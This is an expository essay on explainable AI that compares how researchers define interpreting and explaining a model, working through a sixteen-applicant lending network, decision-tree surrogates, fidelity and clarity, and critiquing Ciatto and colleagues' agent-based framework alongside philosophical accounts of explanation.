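# Interpreting an AI model and explaining it with an interpretable surrogate

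## Neural networks, decision trees and two words used for one another

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It mostly studies machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules that somebody wrote. Researchers have never agreed on what the field's two basic verbs, "interpret" and "explain", mean, or whether they mean different things. Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues argue in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* that the literature often swaps the words by mistake, and they propose to keep them apart. In their account, a person or a piece of software interprets an object by giving it a meaning, while explaining an object means producing another one that is easier to interpret. Judging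 that proposal requires some knowledge of the objects in question, which are mostly neural networks and decision trees.

### What a trained model is

A model in this sense is a function that turns an input into an output. A bank's model might take some facts about an applicant and return "approve" or "refuse". The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write down the rule that the model ends up following. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines machine learning as optimising those parameters so that the model's behaviour "reflects the data or experience".

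*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a neural network, one kind of model, as a collection of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer gives the answer. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error in that answer, adjusting the weights.

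### A lender with sixteen possible applicants

Suppose a lender assigns each applicant an income band and a savings band, each from 0 to 3, giving 16 possible combinations. The lender's model approves an applicant when the two bands add up to at least 3.

| | Savings 0 | Savings 1 | Savings 2 | Savings 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income 0** | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| **Income 1** | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |
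| **Income 2** | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| **Income 3** | approve | approve | approve | approve |

The model approves ten applicants and refuses six. Its rule is deliberately trivial. The model stands in for a neural network whose rule nobody can see, so a loan officer or refused applicant in the example does not know about the addition. Either can submit cases, look at the answers and perhaps open the file of weights. The example is small enough that anyone can check a proposed account of the model against all 16 decisions.

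Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the regulation that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that regulation, a creditor who turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored.

### Why the weights tell a person little

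A network with two neurons and a final sum gets all 16 of the lender's decisions right. Neuron A computes three times the income band, minus the savings band, plus 3. Neuron B computes three times the savings band, minus the income band, plus 3. The network approves if the sum of A and B exceeds 11.

Savings count in an applicant's favor, although someone who looked only at neuron A would conclude the opposite. Neuron B more than offsets the minus sign, and the total comes to twice the income band plus twice the savings band plus 6, which exceeds 11 exactly when the bands sum to 3 or more. Many other sets of weights would give the same 16 answers. A single weight therefore has little meaning alone, and a person has to work through the whole network to learn what any part contributes.

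With two neurons, a patient person can do that algebra. It is easier here because neither neuron's result ever drops below zero, so the nonlinear step changes nothing. In a larger network, that step sets different neurons to zero for different inputs, and the algebra has to be redone for each group of inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the related difficulty that a component of a network can have different functions on different inputs.

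The size of neural networks also makes them hard to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how training adjusts billions of weights and leaves "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher", in which most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. A person can therefore have access to the weights without understanding them. ISO/IEC likewise note that people cannot usually make sense of a decision process stored as millions of parameters.

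OpenAI found a partial exception when it trained small language models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. In one model, the researchers isolated the few connections that determine whether it closes a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. The model still performed the task when they removed everything else, and it failed when they removed those connections. But these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The result suggests that weights can be legible if a developer trains for legibility from the start, but this doesn't help someone interpret an ordinary network already in use.

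Such a model is commonly called a "black box." *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. The concern here is complexity, which would remain even if a court ordered the company to disclose the function.

### How a decision tree reaches an answer

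A decision tree is the stock example of a model that people can read. It starts from a single test on the input, such as "is the income band at least 2?". Each answer leads along a branch, either to another test or to a leaf, and the leaf holds the output. Consider a tree with two tests:

- If the income band is at least 2, approve.
- Otherwise, if the savings band is at least 2, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

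An applicant with income band 1 and savings band 3 fails the income test, passes the savings test and reaches "approve". A loan officer could give that path as the reason for the decision. Ciatto and colleagues compare a network and a tree that have learned the same task from the same examples and perform about equally well. They note that both can be drawn as graphs, but that a person is likely to find the tree more interpretable because its nodes carry meaningful, high-level information.

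That advantage has limits. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) grants that a node can correspond to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, but this works only if the inputs mean something to the person. He denies that trees are inherently interpretable, because a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. In the lender's case, a tree with yes-or-no tests on one band at a time needs at least six tests to reproduce all 16 decisions, yet it can be laid out so that no applicant faces more than three. Following one decision is therefore easier than understanding the whole tree.

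### Surrogates, local and global

When a network's weights are unreadable, an obvious step is to build a readable tree that behaves like the network. A simpler model that copies another is called a surrogate, and the network it copies is the underlying model. The two-test tree above can serve as a surrogate for the lender's model and agrees with it on 14 of the 16 applicants. The tree approves the other two, one with income 2 and savings 0 and one with income 0 and savings 2, but the lender refuses them. The degree of agreement is called fidelity.

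That tree is a global surrogate because it is meant to cover every applicant. A local surrogate covers only a neighbourhood, such as the applicants in income band 1. For them, the rule "approve if the savings band is at least 2" matches the lender four times out of four, and a refused applicant in that band could learn from it exactly what to change. Over all 16 applicants, the same rule matches the lender only 12 times. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) likewise distinguish knowing which patterns hold in general from knowing the reasons for a specific decision, and they give a rejected loan application as an example of such a decision. LIME, a well-known local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, generates variations on a single input, records the underlying model's outputs for them, and fits a simple linear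 formula to the results.

Surrogates belong to a wider group of methods called "post hoc" because an analyst applies them after training. Other post hoc methods produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered in an image, or a list of similar past cases. If the lender had trained a tree on its old loan records and used it to make decisions, that tree would be the lender's model, not a surrogate. A surrogate tree is trained later to copy the network, which the lender keeps using to make decisions.

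### Two words without a settled use

Building the two-test tree is different from reading it, but researchers have not agreed on which to call interpreting and which to call explaining.

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines "interpret" as "to explain or to present in understandable terms", and define interpretability as the ability to do this for a human. They also say a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition of interpretability depends on a term that has no formal definition.

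Lipton holds that the term "interpretability" has no agreed meaning and covers at least two families of ideas, transparency (an understanding of how the model works) and post-hoc explanation. He adds that if human beings are interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense, since people give reasons for their decisions without revealing how their brains reached them. Ciatto and colleagues simplify this when they report that he essentially maps interpretability onto transparency and explanation onto post-hoc interpretation. But Lipton himself uses the phrase "post-hoc interpretability", so in his vocabulary the lender's surrogate tree falls under interpretability as well.

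Rudin reports that most people in the field now use "explanation" to mean the surrogate itself, a second model meant to reproduce most of what a black box does. She objects to this usage and would rather call such models summaries of predictions. She calls a model interpretable if its makers constrained it from the outset so that people can use or understand it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey with the same concern, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

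Official bodies have not settled the terminology. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term.

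Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reviews a selection of this literature, finds no consensus and sorts it into three positions. Some writers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability and hold that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the terms interchangeably. These positions cannot all be right about the same two concepts, because the second contradicts the first and the third treats the two concepts as one. Writers in the first group use "interpretation" for how a model operates and "explanation" for why it produced a result, which is the reverse of NIST's usage.

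Zhong counts Doshi-Velez and Kim among the authors who explicitly distinguish the two notions, whereas Ciatto and colleagues say that Doshi-Velez and Kim collapse them into one. The wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition seems to support Ciatto and colleagues' reading.

Some of this confusion is only about vocabulary, and a glossary would fix it. It becomes a practical problem when a rule or a contract uses one of the words. A lender required to make its model "interpretable" could replace the network with a tree, keep the network and attach a surrogate, or keep the network without a surrogate and test whether its staff understand the decisions. These options differ in cost and in how they can fail.

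Researchers also disagree about where interpretation and explanation are located, which no glossary would resolve. Broniatowski treats both as distinct mental representations in the user's head. In his example of a dashboard warning light, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. Ciatto and colleagues place only interpretation in the head. They treat explanation as a computation that anyone could in principle repeat with the same result. Their division raises the question of whether interpretation really depends on the reader's state of mind, so that the same two-test tree can mean one thing to a loan officer and another to the applicant she has just refused. If it does, a second question is what a formal framework can still make objective.

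## The agent-based definitions of interpretation and explanation

Ciatto and colleagues call the reader an "agent" because they come from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how independent actors, whether programs or people, interact. Their 2020 framework consists of a few definitions and inequalities, short enough to check by hand on the lender's 16 applicants.

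### A separate scale for each reader

The meaning that an agent A assigns to an object X depends on A's state of mind and background knowledge, and Ciatto and colleagues see no need to define it further. They instead define a function I_A(X) for how easily A arrives at that meaning. Its value is between 0 and 1, and is higher when A needs less mental or computational effort to understand X. They give the example of road signs, which use symbols because drivers understand symbols quickly.

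Ciatto and colleagues don't require anyone to measure I_A. They accept that most agents' minds are inaccessible and say they care only about the order of the values, where I_A(X) > I_A(Y) means that A finds X more interpretable than Y. The scale also has no standard of correctness, so a loan officer who quickly attaches the wrong meaning to a diagram could still give it a high value.

Explanation is a function E that maps X to a new object X′, "possibly" in such a way that I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A.

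### Models, displays and two thresholds

The officer, like anyone else, sees a model only through something like a drawing of its neurons, a formula or a file of numbers, so Ciatto and colleagues put a representation between the model and its reader. They write it R = r(M, Z), where M is the model, Z is a set of inputs and r is a way of displaying how M behaves on them. The reader's I_A then applies to R. One network can have several representations, and Ciatto and colleagues expect people to find a plot of its decision boundary (the line between approvals and refusals) far easier to interpret than a drawing of its structure.

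An explanation strategy takes M and Z and returns a second model, M′ = E(M, Z), which accepts the same inputs and gives the same kind of output. Two conditions apply to it:

- M′ is δ-admissible if Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ. Here M(Z) and M′(Z) are the two models' outputs on Z, and Δf measures how far apart they are.
- M′ is ε-clear for A if I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε, where R′ is some representation of M′ and R is the representation of the original model.

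Admissibility depends only on the two models, while clarity also depends on a reader. The analyst picks the thresholds for both, δ for admissibility and ε for clarity. Ciatto and colleagues describe δ as arbitrarily small and ε as arbitrarily big, but both have limits. They allow δ = 0, in which case even a perfect copy is inadmissible, because no difference is below zero. If ε is 1 or more, nothing can be clear, because I_A is always between 0 and 1.

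The choice of Z determines whether an explanation is local or global. In the global case, Z contains all the input data at hand. For the lender that means every possible applicant, but a bank usually has records for only a small share of them, so a surrogate could pass the global test without being checked on most applicants.

At the other extreme, Z can contain a single applicant. Ciatto and colleagues say their local definitions cover this case too, but the fidelity condition is then very easy to meet. If the applicant was refused, a model that refuses everybody matches the lender's decision, so it is admissible at any positive δ, and it would also be very easy to read. Their discussion of explanations of single outcomes is better because it requires a match on the inputs surrounding the case.

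### One tree, two readers

The smallest useful surrogate for the lender's network is a tree with one test, which approves an applicant if the income band is at least 2. It approves the applicant with income 2 and savings 0, whom the network refuses. It also refuses three applicants whom the network approves, one with income 0 and savings 3 and two with income 1 and savings of 2 or 3. It therefore agrees with the network on 12 of the 16 applicants.

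If Δf is the share of applicants on whom the two models disagree, it equals 4/16, or 0.25, so the tree is admissible at δ = 0.3 but not at δ = 0.1. Adding the savings test from the earlier two-test tree lowers Δf to 0.125, which still exceeds 0.1. The framework gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another, so a tree can be called admissible only relative to a stated δ.

It also means little without Z. The one-test tree makes no errors on the four applicants in income band 3, but it gets two of the four in band 1 wrong, a disagreement of 0.5, which fails even the looser threshold. An applicant in band 1 would be relying on a surrogate that fails for his band, even though it passes overall.

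In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found this pattern in an experiment. He trained a neural network on synthetic data, chose 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a simple surrogate around each to explain it. The average squared difference between the two models' predicted probabilities was about twice as large close to the chosen points (0.1094) as over the whole neighbourhoods (0.0536). Burger also separates the inputs used to fit a surrogate from the inputs used to judge it, whereas Ciatto and colleagues use the same Z for both.

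Calculating clarity requires values for I_A, and the ones below are invented. The network is shown as a list of weights and the tree as a diagram. The officer works with such diagrams every day, but the applicant has never seen one and doesn't know what salary "income band 2" corresponds to.

| Reader | Network, as weights | One-test tree, as a diagram | Gain | Clear at ε = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
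| Loan officer | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 | yes |
| Applicant | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | no |

Both readers find the tree easier to understand than the weights, so it meets the basic condition I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for each, but it is ε-clear only for the officer.

### Four problems in the same notation

Ciatto and colleagues test whether their definitions cover existing work by applying them to a well-known classification of methods. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four problems.

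| Problem | What the analyst must compute | Condition for reader A | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | A global surrogate M′ = E(M) | δ-admissible and ε-clear | A tree for all 16 applicants |
| Outcome explanation | A local surrogate M′ = E(M, Z) | δ-admissible and ε-clear on Z | A savings rule for income band 1 |
| Model inspection | A new display R′ = r′(M) | I_A(R′) > I_A(R) | The network's 16 decisions in a grid |
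| Transparent box design | A readable classifier M, built from data | I_A(R) > 1 − δ | A tree trained on old loan records |

Guidotti and colleagues require a surrogate that humans can understand, without saying which humans. In their translation, Ciatto and colleagues specify the reader who must understand it. This seems to be an improvement, since one verdict on whether the surrogate is understandable would otherwise have to cover both the officer and the applicant. Guidotti and colleagues also include a function that derives the explanation from the surrogate, for example by reading off the path that a case follows through a tree. Ciatto and colleagues drop that function and treat the surrogate itself as the explanation.

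Model inspection involves no surrogate, so an analyst who prints the network's decisions as a 4-by-4 grid has found a better representation of them but has not explained the network under these definitions. Ciatto and colleagues consider it a strength that the framework makes this distinction.

However, they don't keep to the division. They list partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input varies, as examples of both model explanation and inspection. They also treat saliency maps (heat maps of an image) as both explanation strategies and representations. By their own formula, E has to return a model that can take an applicant and give a decision. Plots and heat maps can't do that, so both belong with the representations.

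Two of the conditions are also too weak. For inspection, R′ only has to be easier to read than R. No formula requires it to be accurate, so a display method that drew a green tick for every model would pass. Only the informal remark that a representation aims to highlight the model's behaviour rules this out. In transparent box design, the classifier only has to be readable, so one that refuses every applicant would qualify, although Guidotti and colleagues want a model that is accurate as well as interpretable. The symbol δ, used earlier for a limit on disagreement, is also used here for a margin on readability.

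Transparent box design matters to the other problems because some explanation strategies include it. A "pedagogical" strategy trains a readable model on the network's outputs for a set of inputs, without examining the network's internals, much as the lender might train a decision tree on old loan records.

### From network to tree, and from explainer to listener

Ciatto and colleagues say that someone can try to make a model more understandable by looking for a better representation of it or by producing a new model. They argue that in practice people will do both, because each family of models has only a few natural representations. A network can be shown as a graph or as a formula over arrays of numbers, and most people find both hard to understand. Unlike a tree, it ordinarily cannot be shown as a sequence of choices. So the analyst extracts a tree from the network, which is the explanation,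 and then shows the tree as a diagram, which is the representation that the officer interprets.

The two directions are hard to tell apart when the surrogate has perfect fidelity. Ciatto and colleagues treat a model simply as a function, and the network and the six-test tree that reproduces all its decisions are the same function. Their notation therefore gives no reason to call the tree a second model rather than another display of the first.

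The last step, from the diagram to the listener, can fail. If the listener finds the surrogate as easy to understand as the explainer does, both are satisfied. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that this is why people use "explaining" for the whole sequence, including interpretation. The applicant in the table is not satisfied, and for such cases Ciatto and colleagues propose a conversation. The listener asks about the model's behaviour, and the explainer replies with either a different representation of the same model or a surrogate in its natural representation. The listener can object to part or all of the reply, which starts another round. If the explainer reaches the finest level of detail without satisfying the listener, it announces that it has nothing to add and the explanation has failed.

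They insist here that no agent explains something to itself. Their earlier definitions are hard to reconcile with this, because A stands for both the agent that produces the surrogate and the agent that finds it clearer. Using A for the analyst and B for the reader would fix this, and the clarity condition would then refer to I_B.

The 2020 paper only sketches the conversation. *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) defines it in detail for software that makes recommendations, with 13 types of message. A user who receives a recommendation can ask why. If the answer doesn't help, the user can send the message "Unclear", and the software has to try again.

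Suppose an applicant with income 1 and savings 1 asks the lender's software why it refused him. It sends the one-test tree, and he replies that it is unclear. A sensible second attempt would be to send the local rule for his income band, which is that applicants need savings band 2. Unlike the tree, this rule includes savings.

The "Unclear" message identifies the explanation that failed but, unlike the messages for rejecting a recommendation, has no field for the reason. The explainer therefore learns little more than that its last explanation failed, which is roughly what one would expect if nobody can observe I_A directly.

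### Repairing the formulas

Ciatto and colleagues describe Δf as a performance difference, and performance normally means success against the true outcomes. On that reading, a surrogate could pass while often contradicting the model it copies. Suppose the lender knew who would have repaid, and the network was right about two of the four applicants on whom it and the one-test tree differ. The tree would be right about the other two, so both models would have the same score over all 16 applicants and the difference would be zero. In general, two yes-or-no models with the same error rate e, where e is at most a half, can disagree on up to 2e of the cases. For example, two models with 75% accuracy could give opposite answers for half of all applicants.

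Real models that are equally accurate can give different outputs for the same input. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 image classifiers in groups of 50 on five kinds of medical image. Within a group, the classifiers differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. All but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the classifiers in one blood cell group gave conflicting diagnoses on 1.2% of images, and those in one breast ultrasound group did so on 50%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate model would approve.

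The notation causes a further difficulty because Δf takes only two sets of outputs, not the inputs or the true outcomes. The lender's network produces the set "approve, refuse", and so does a model that reverses all its decisions. Read literally, Δf therefore has the same value for that model as for an exact copy of the network.

Guidotti and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reserving "accuracy" for comparison with the true outcomes and "fidelity" for comparison with the black box. They compute fidelity with the accuracy formula, but replace the true outcomes with the black box's outputs. The network scores 16 out of 16 against its own outputs, and the one-test tree scores 12. The performance difference is then 4/16, which equals the rate of disagreement, provided the analyst compares the outputs applicant by applicant. Ciatto and colleagues probably intend this comparison, since they introduce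 Δf to define fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites other work with the same ambiguity, which calculates fidelity against either the true labels or the black box's predictions.

Clarity has a different problem, because it depends on the scale of I_A. If only the order of I_A's values matters, any rescaling that preserves the order should leave every verdict unchanged. Taking the square root of each value in the officer and applicant table preserves the order. The officer's values become 0.2 and 0.8, and her gain is still 0.6. The applicant's become 0.1 and 0.5, so his gain rises from 0.24 to 0.4, and the tree becomes clear to him at ε = 0.3 even though only the scale has changed. The condition for a transparent box, I_A(R) > 1 − δ, has the same problem, because taking square roots repeatedly raises any value above zero past 1 − δ.

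The simplest repair is to drop ε and ask only whether the reader ranks the tree above the weights, but this no longer distinguishes a slight gain from a large one. Another option that also uses only order is to pick a benchmark, such as a one-sentence refusal letter that the applicant can follow, and ask whether he finds the tree at least as easy to follow. Keeping the subtraction requires a score for which differences are meaningful, such as the number of the network's 16 decisions that a reader predicts correctly. That would mean giving up the idea that nobody has to measure I_A.

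Clarity also depends on which representations the reader compares. The definition refers to "the original model representation", as though the network had only one. Ciatto and colleagues recognise that several readings fit and leave the choice to future work. The weakest they mention requires some representation of the surrogate to be clearer than some representation of the original, while the strongest requires every representation of the surrogate to be clearer than the original's clearest one.

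Suppose the officer gives the 4-by-4 grid of the network's decisions a value of 0.81. The tree, at 0.64, scores higher than the list of weights and so passes the weakest test, but it scores lower than the grid and so fails the strongest. An intermediate test, which requires the surrogate's best display to score higher than the original's best display, seems the most useful for deciding whether to build a surrogate. The tree fails this test too, as it should, because the officer finds the grid easier and the grid contains no errors. With 30 inputs instead of two, the grid would be too large to print, and the tree might well score higher.

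### Whether explanation is objective

Ciatto and colleagues conclude that interpretation is subjective and that explanation is "subtly objective". They argue that explaining is a repeatable computation, which does not depend on an agent's perceptions or state of mind. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020), the short version of the work, uses "objective" instead of "subtly objective" and defines E without the word "possibly".

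Without that word, a function E is an explanation only if some agent finds the result easier to interpret, so whether an analyst has explained anything depends on the agent. Including the word removes this dependence, but the definition then excludes almost nothing. Even a function that scrambles a readable tree into nonsense qualifies, because it maps one object to another. The phrase "for some agent" also restricts little, because agents include software. A program that can parse weights but not trees would find a network easier to interpret than a tree, so turning a tree into a network would count as explaining it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) borrows the definitions but keeps the dependence on an agent, defining explaining as producing details or reasons so that an agent obtains a more interpretable object.

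Reproducibility is too weak a property to support the argument. A software reader in a fixed state would assign the same value to the same diagram every time, so its interpretation would be reproducible but would still depend on its state.

A surrogate can be reproduced only if the analyst records everything that went into producing it. Burger built local surrogates for 250 people in a census dataset and varied how he sampled the inputs around each person. This changed the surrogates' coefficients without comparably changing how closely they matched the underlying model. Two analysts who sampled differently could therefore give the same person different reasons with about equal fidelity.

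The reader's state of mind can even be an input to the explanation. In the software library that accompanies the 2023 protocol, the component that computes explanations may use a stored profile of the user. Anyone with the profile could repeat the computation, but a different user might get a different explanation.

The claim is defensible if "possibly" expresses an aim. Explaining then means running a stated procedure on a stated model and stated inputs, in the hope that a reader will find the result easier to understand. The officer and the applicant can both check whether the procedure returned the one-test tree. They would also agree that the tree and the network disagree on four of 16 applicants, once somebody has fixed the inputs, the weight of each input and the measure of disagreement. But whether the tree is clear depends on the person reading it, as Ciatto and colleagues concede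 when they call an explanation's effectiveness subjective. So an explanation's production and fidelity are objective, relative to choices the analyst has to state, but its success depends on the reader.

A later survey of 132 extraction methods, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2025), fits this reading fairly well. It describes explanation as an activity "aimed at" making an object clear to some observer, and defines extraction as any algorithm that takes a trained model and returns symbolic knowledge with high fidelity. If "symbolic" refers only to form, that is, to symbols that combine according to a grammar and can each carry a meaning, an analyst can check whether an algorithm meets the definition without consulting a reader. But the survey also uses "symbolic" as a synonym for "intelligible" to humans, which makes the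 definition depend on a reader again.

Zhong makes similar distinctions but uses different terms. He does not count running a computational module as a person's interpretation, and he holds that one must observe separately whether the recipient understands the output. But he uses "explanation" to mean constructing an account and communicating it to somebody, and he denies that explanations are purely objective.

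On the reading where the claim holds, an explanation is still an explanation even if nobody understands it. A lender that sends an applicant the one-test tree has, in this sense, explained its network to him even if he doesn't understand the diagram. A regulator who wanted more would also have to require that the explanation be clear, and specify to whom.

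## Definitions that draw the line elsewhere

Ciatto and colleagues use "explaining" for producing a tree and "interpreting" for reading it. Other writers also distinguish two notions but draw the line elsewhere, and some use the words almost the other way round. Suppose an analyst at the lender records the network's 16 decisions, fits the two-test tree to them and shows the diagram to the loan officer, who comes to see roughly how the network treats applicants. Writers disagree about which of these steps to call explaining, which to call interpreting, and whether the lender already had an explanation before the analyst began.

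### An explanation made of weights

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would say that it did. They take their idea of explanation from the philosophy of science, where an explanation has a thing to be explained (the explanandum), material that explains it (the explanans) and a process connecting the two. They use four accounts of that process. In the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim published in 1948, the process is a sound deduction and the explanans includes at least one law or law-like statement.

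The lender's network meets that standard. The law-like statement is that the network approves an applicant if neuron A plus neuron B exceeds 11. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 1, each neuron gives 5, so the total is 10 and it follows that the network refuses the applicant. Anyone with the weights can explain any of the 16 decisions this way, though few people would find the explanation enlightening.

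Erasmus and colleagues use "interpreting" to mean turning such an explanation into another that is easier to understand. They call the starting explanation the interpretandum and the new one the interpretans. Here the interpretandum is the arithmetic with the neurons. The interpretans uses the tree instead: the network refuses applicants whose bands are both below 2, this applicant's bands are both 1, and so the network refuses him. On this definition, extracting the tree is part of interpreting, whereas Ciatto and colleagues call it explaining. Both groups describe a move from something hard to follow to something easier, so up to this point they differ only in terminology.

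Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations in three ways, one of which is by whether they are partial or total. A partial interpretation explains the same thing as before by different means, as the tree does for this refusal. In a total interpretation, the thing being explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans) and the process of explanation all change. Suppose the applicant asks why the network refuses people with income band 1 and savings band 1, without knowing what the bands mean. Replacing the bands with sums of money in both the question and the answer changes every part of the explanation, so the interpretation is total.

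An interpretation can also be local or global, but only by comparison. One explanation is local relative to another if it accounts for a subset of the outcomes that the other accounts for. The savings rule for income band 1 is local relative to the two-test tree because it covers four of the tree's 16 applicants.

Finally, the interpretans may approximate the interpretandum, as the two-test tree does by matching 14 of 16 decisions. Or it may be isomorphic to it, with the same structure in a more familiar form. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a tree that matches a network to any desired accuracy has, in a way, gone beyond approximation into isomorphism. That stretches the term, because the six-test tree reproduces all the lender's decisions but has nothing that corresponds to the two neurons.

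Approximation also fits badly with their requirement that an explanation be a sound deduction, which needs true premises. The tree's only refusing leaf supplies a true premise, since the network does refuse all four applicants whose income and savings bands are both below 2. But the tree approves all eight applicants in income bands 2 and 3, and the network refuses one of them, who has income 2 and savings 0. The tree cannot explain that refusal, because it predicts an approval. For the other seven, it can at best support an inductive-statistical explanation, another of the four accounts, in which a statistical law makes the outcome likely. So by their own definition, an approximate interpretans can fail to be an explanation.

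### Whether complexity can defeat an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues reject the belief, held by many researchers, that a more accurate model tends to be harder to explain. They argue that if a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it also follows from those observations and ten more detailed laws that together entail the original one. The new explanation is longer and harder to take in, but it is still a deduction from laws.

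They repeat the argument for the other three accounts. In a statistical explanation, extra information may change how likely the outcome is, but the inference is still inductive. Of the remaining two accounts, one explains an event by its place in a network of causes, and the other by the parts of a mechanism and what those parts do. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They conclude that adding complexity never makes a thing less explainable, though it can make it harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person.

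Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments on 77% of images. A deductive explanation of one result would list every weight, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system outputs the most probable class. This explanation would have the same form as the lender's sum of two neurons but be far longer.

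The argument seems valid, but it establishes less than the slogan "networks are explainable" suggests. It starts from an explanation that somebody already has and adds detail to it. An applicant who can only submit cases and see the answers doesn't have the weights, so he can't state the premises. Erasmus and colleagues also accept that accuracy can trade off against understanding, so the trade-off between accuracy and explainability remains under a different name.

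They admit that readers may find the definition too broad, because it counts many bad or dissatisfying explanations as explanations. In lending, for example, a list of weights would explain a refusal under this definition, but it would hardly give an applicant the principal reasons that US credit rules require.

### Whether an explanation has to help its audience

Pragmatist philosophers would not call that list an explanation. They hold that an explanation must suit its audience, and some say it succeeds only if it produces understanding. Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to the question of why one thing happened rather than another. The applicant with income 1 and savings 1 wants to know why the network refused him rather than approving him. "You needed savings band 2" answers his question, but he would have to do more algebra to get an answer from the neurons' total of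 10.

Peter Achinstein goes further and treats explaining as giving people the knowledge they ask for. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a network that scores how similar two pictures are. Showing a user both pictures, so she can check the score herself, may be enough of an explanation. The pictures reveal nothing about how the network works, and they would fail the deductive standard because the score doesn't follow from them alone.

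Erasmus and colleagues reply that an analyst can choose whichever of the four kinds of explanation suits the audience without making the audience part of the definition. They add that pragmatists also divide an explanation into what is explained (the explanandum) and what explains it (the explanans), and only attach further conditions, so a pragmatist could adapt Erasmus and colleagues' account of interpretation.

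Their main reply is that failing to understand something doesn't imply being unable to explain it. According to much recent philosophy, a person who understands something has an explanation of it and also meets some further condition, such as "grasping" the explanation. Someone may therefore have the explanation without meeting the further condition. The loan officer, for example, could work through the neurons' arithmetic correctly and still have no idea what kind of applicant the network favours.

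This reply is unlikely to persuade a committed pragmatist, who makes usefulness to an audience part of what "explanation" means and doesn't need to infer it from a theory of understanding. The theories that Erasmus and colleagues cite already hold that an explanation can exist before anybody understands it, which is the point in dispute. A better argument for their usage is that it helps to diagnose failures. If an applicant complains, the lender needs to know whether its account was false or was true but too hard for him to understand. Their usage conveniently provides a word for a true account that the applicant didn't understand.

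### The same tree under other names

Rosenfeld and Richardson agree with the pragmatists about the audience, but they nearly swap the labels "interpretation" and "explanation". They define an interpretation as a function that takes a learning algorithm with its features, training records and target labels, and returns a representation of the algorithm's logic. The two-test tree would be such a representation. The analyst supplies the interpretation, and the explanation is what the user, here the officer, comes to understand from it.

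Much of Rosenfeld and Richardson's terminology translates directly into the agent-based framework. Their "explicitness", meaning how readily the intended user understands the representation, corresponds to clarity. Their "faithfulness" resembles fidelity, and they treat the two terms as equivalent, but they define it as similarity between the logic of the representation and the logic of the model. Ciatto and colleagues compare only outputs, which is a substantive difference. The six-test tree agrees with the network on every applicant, so it has perfect fidelity under the output-based definition. But it tests one band at a time while the network adds the bands together, so on a strict reading of Rosenfeld and Richardson it may still be unfaithful.

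They write the explanation as E = I(L(R × F, T)), where L is the algorithm, R the records, F the features, T the target and I the interpretation. This formula has no term for the user, but they expect two users to reach different explanations from the same interpretation, which is possible only if the user is also an input.

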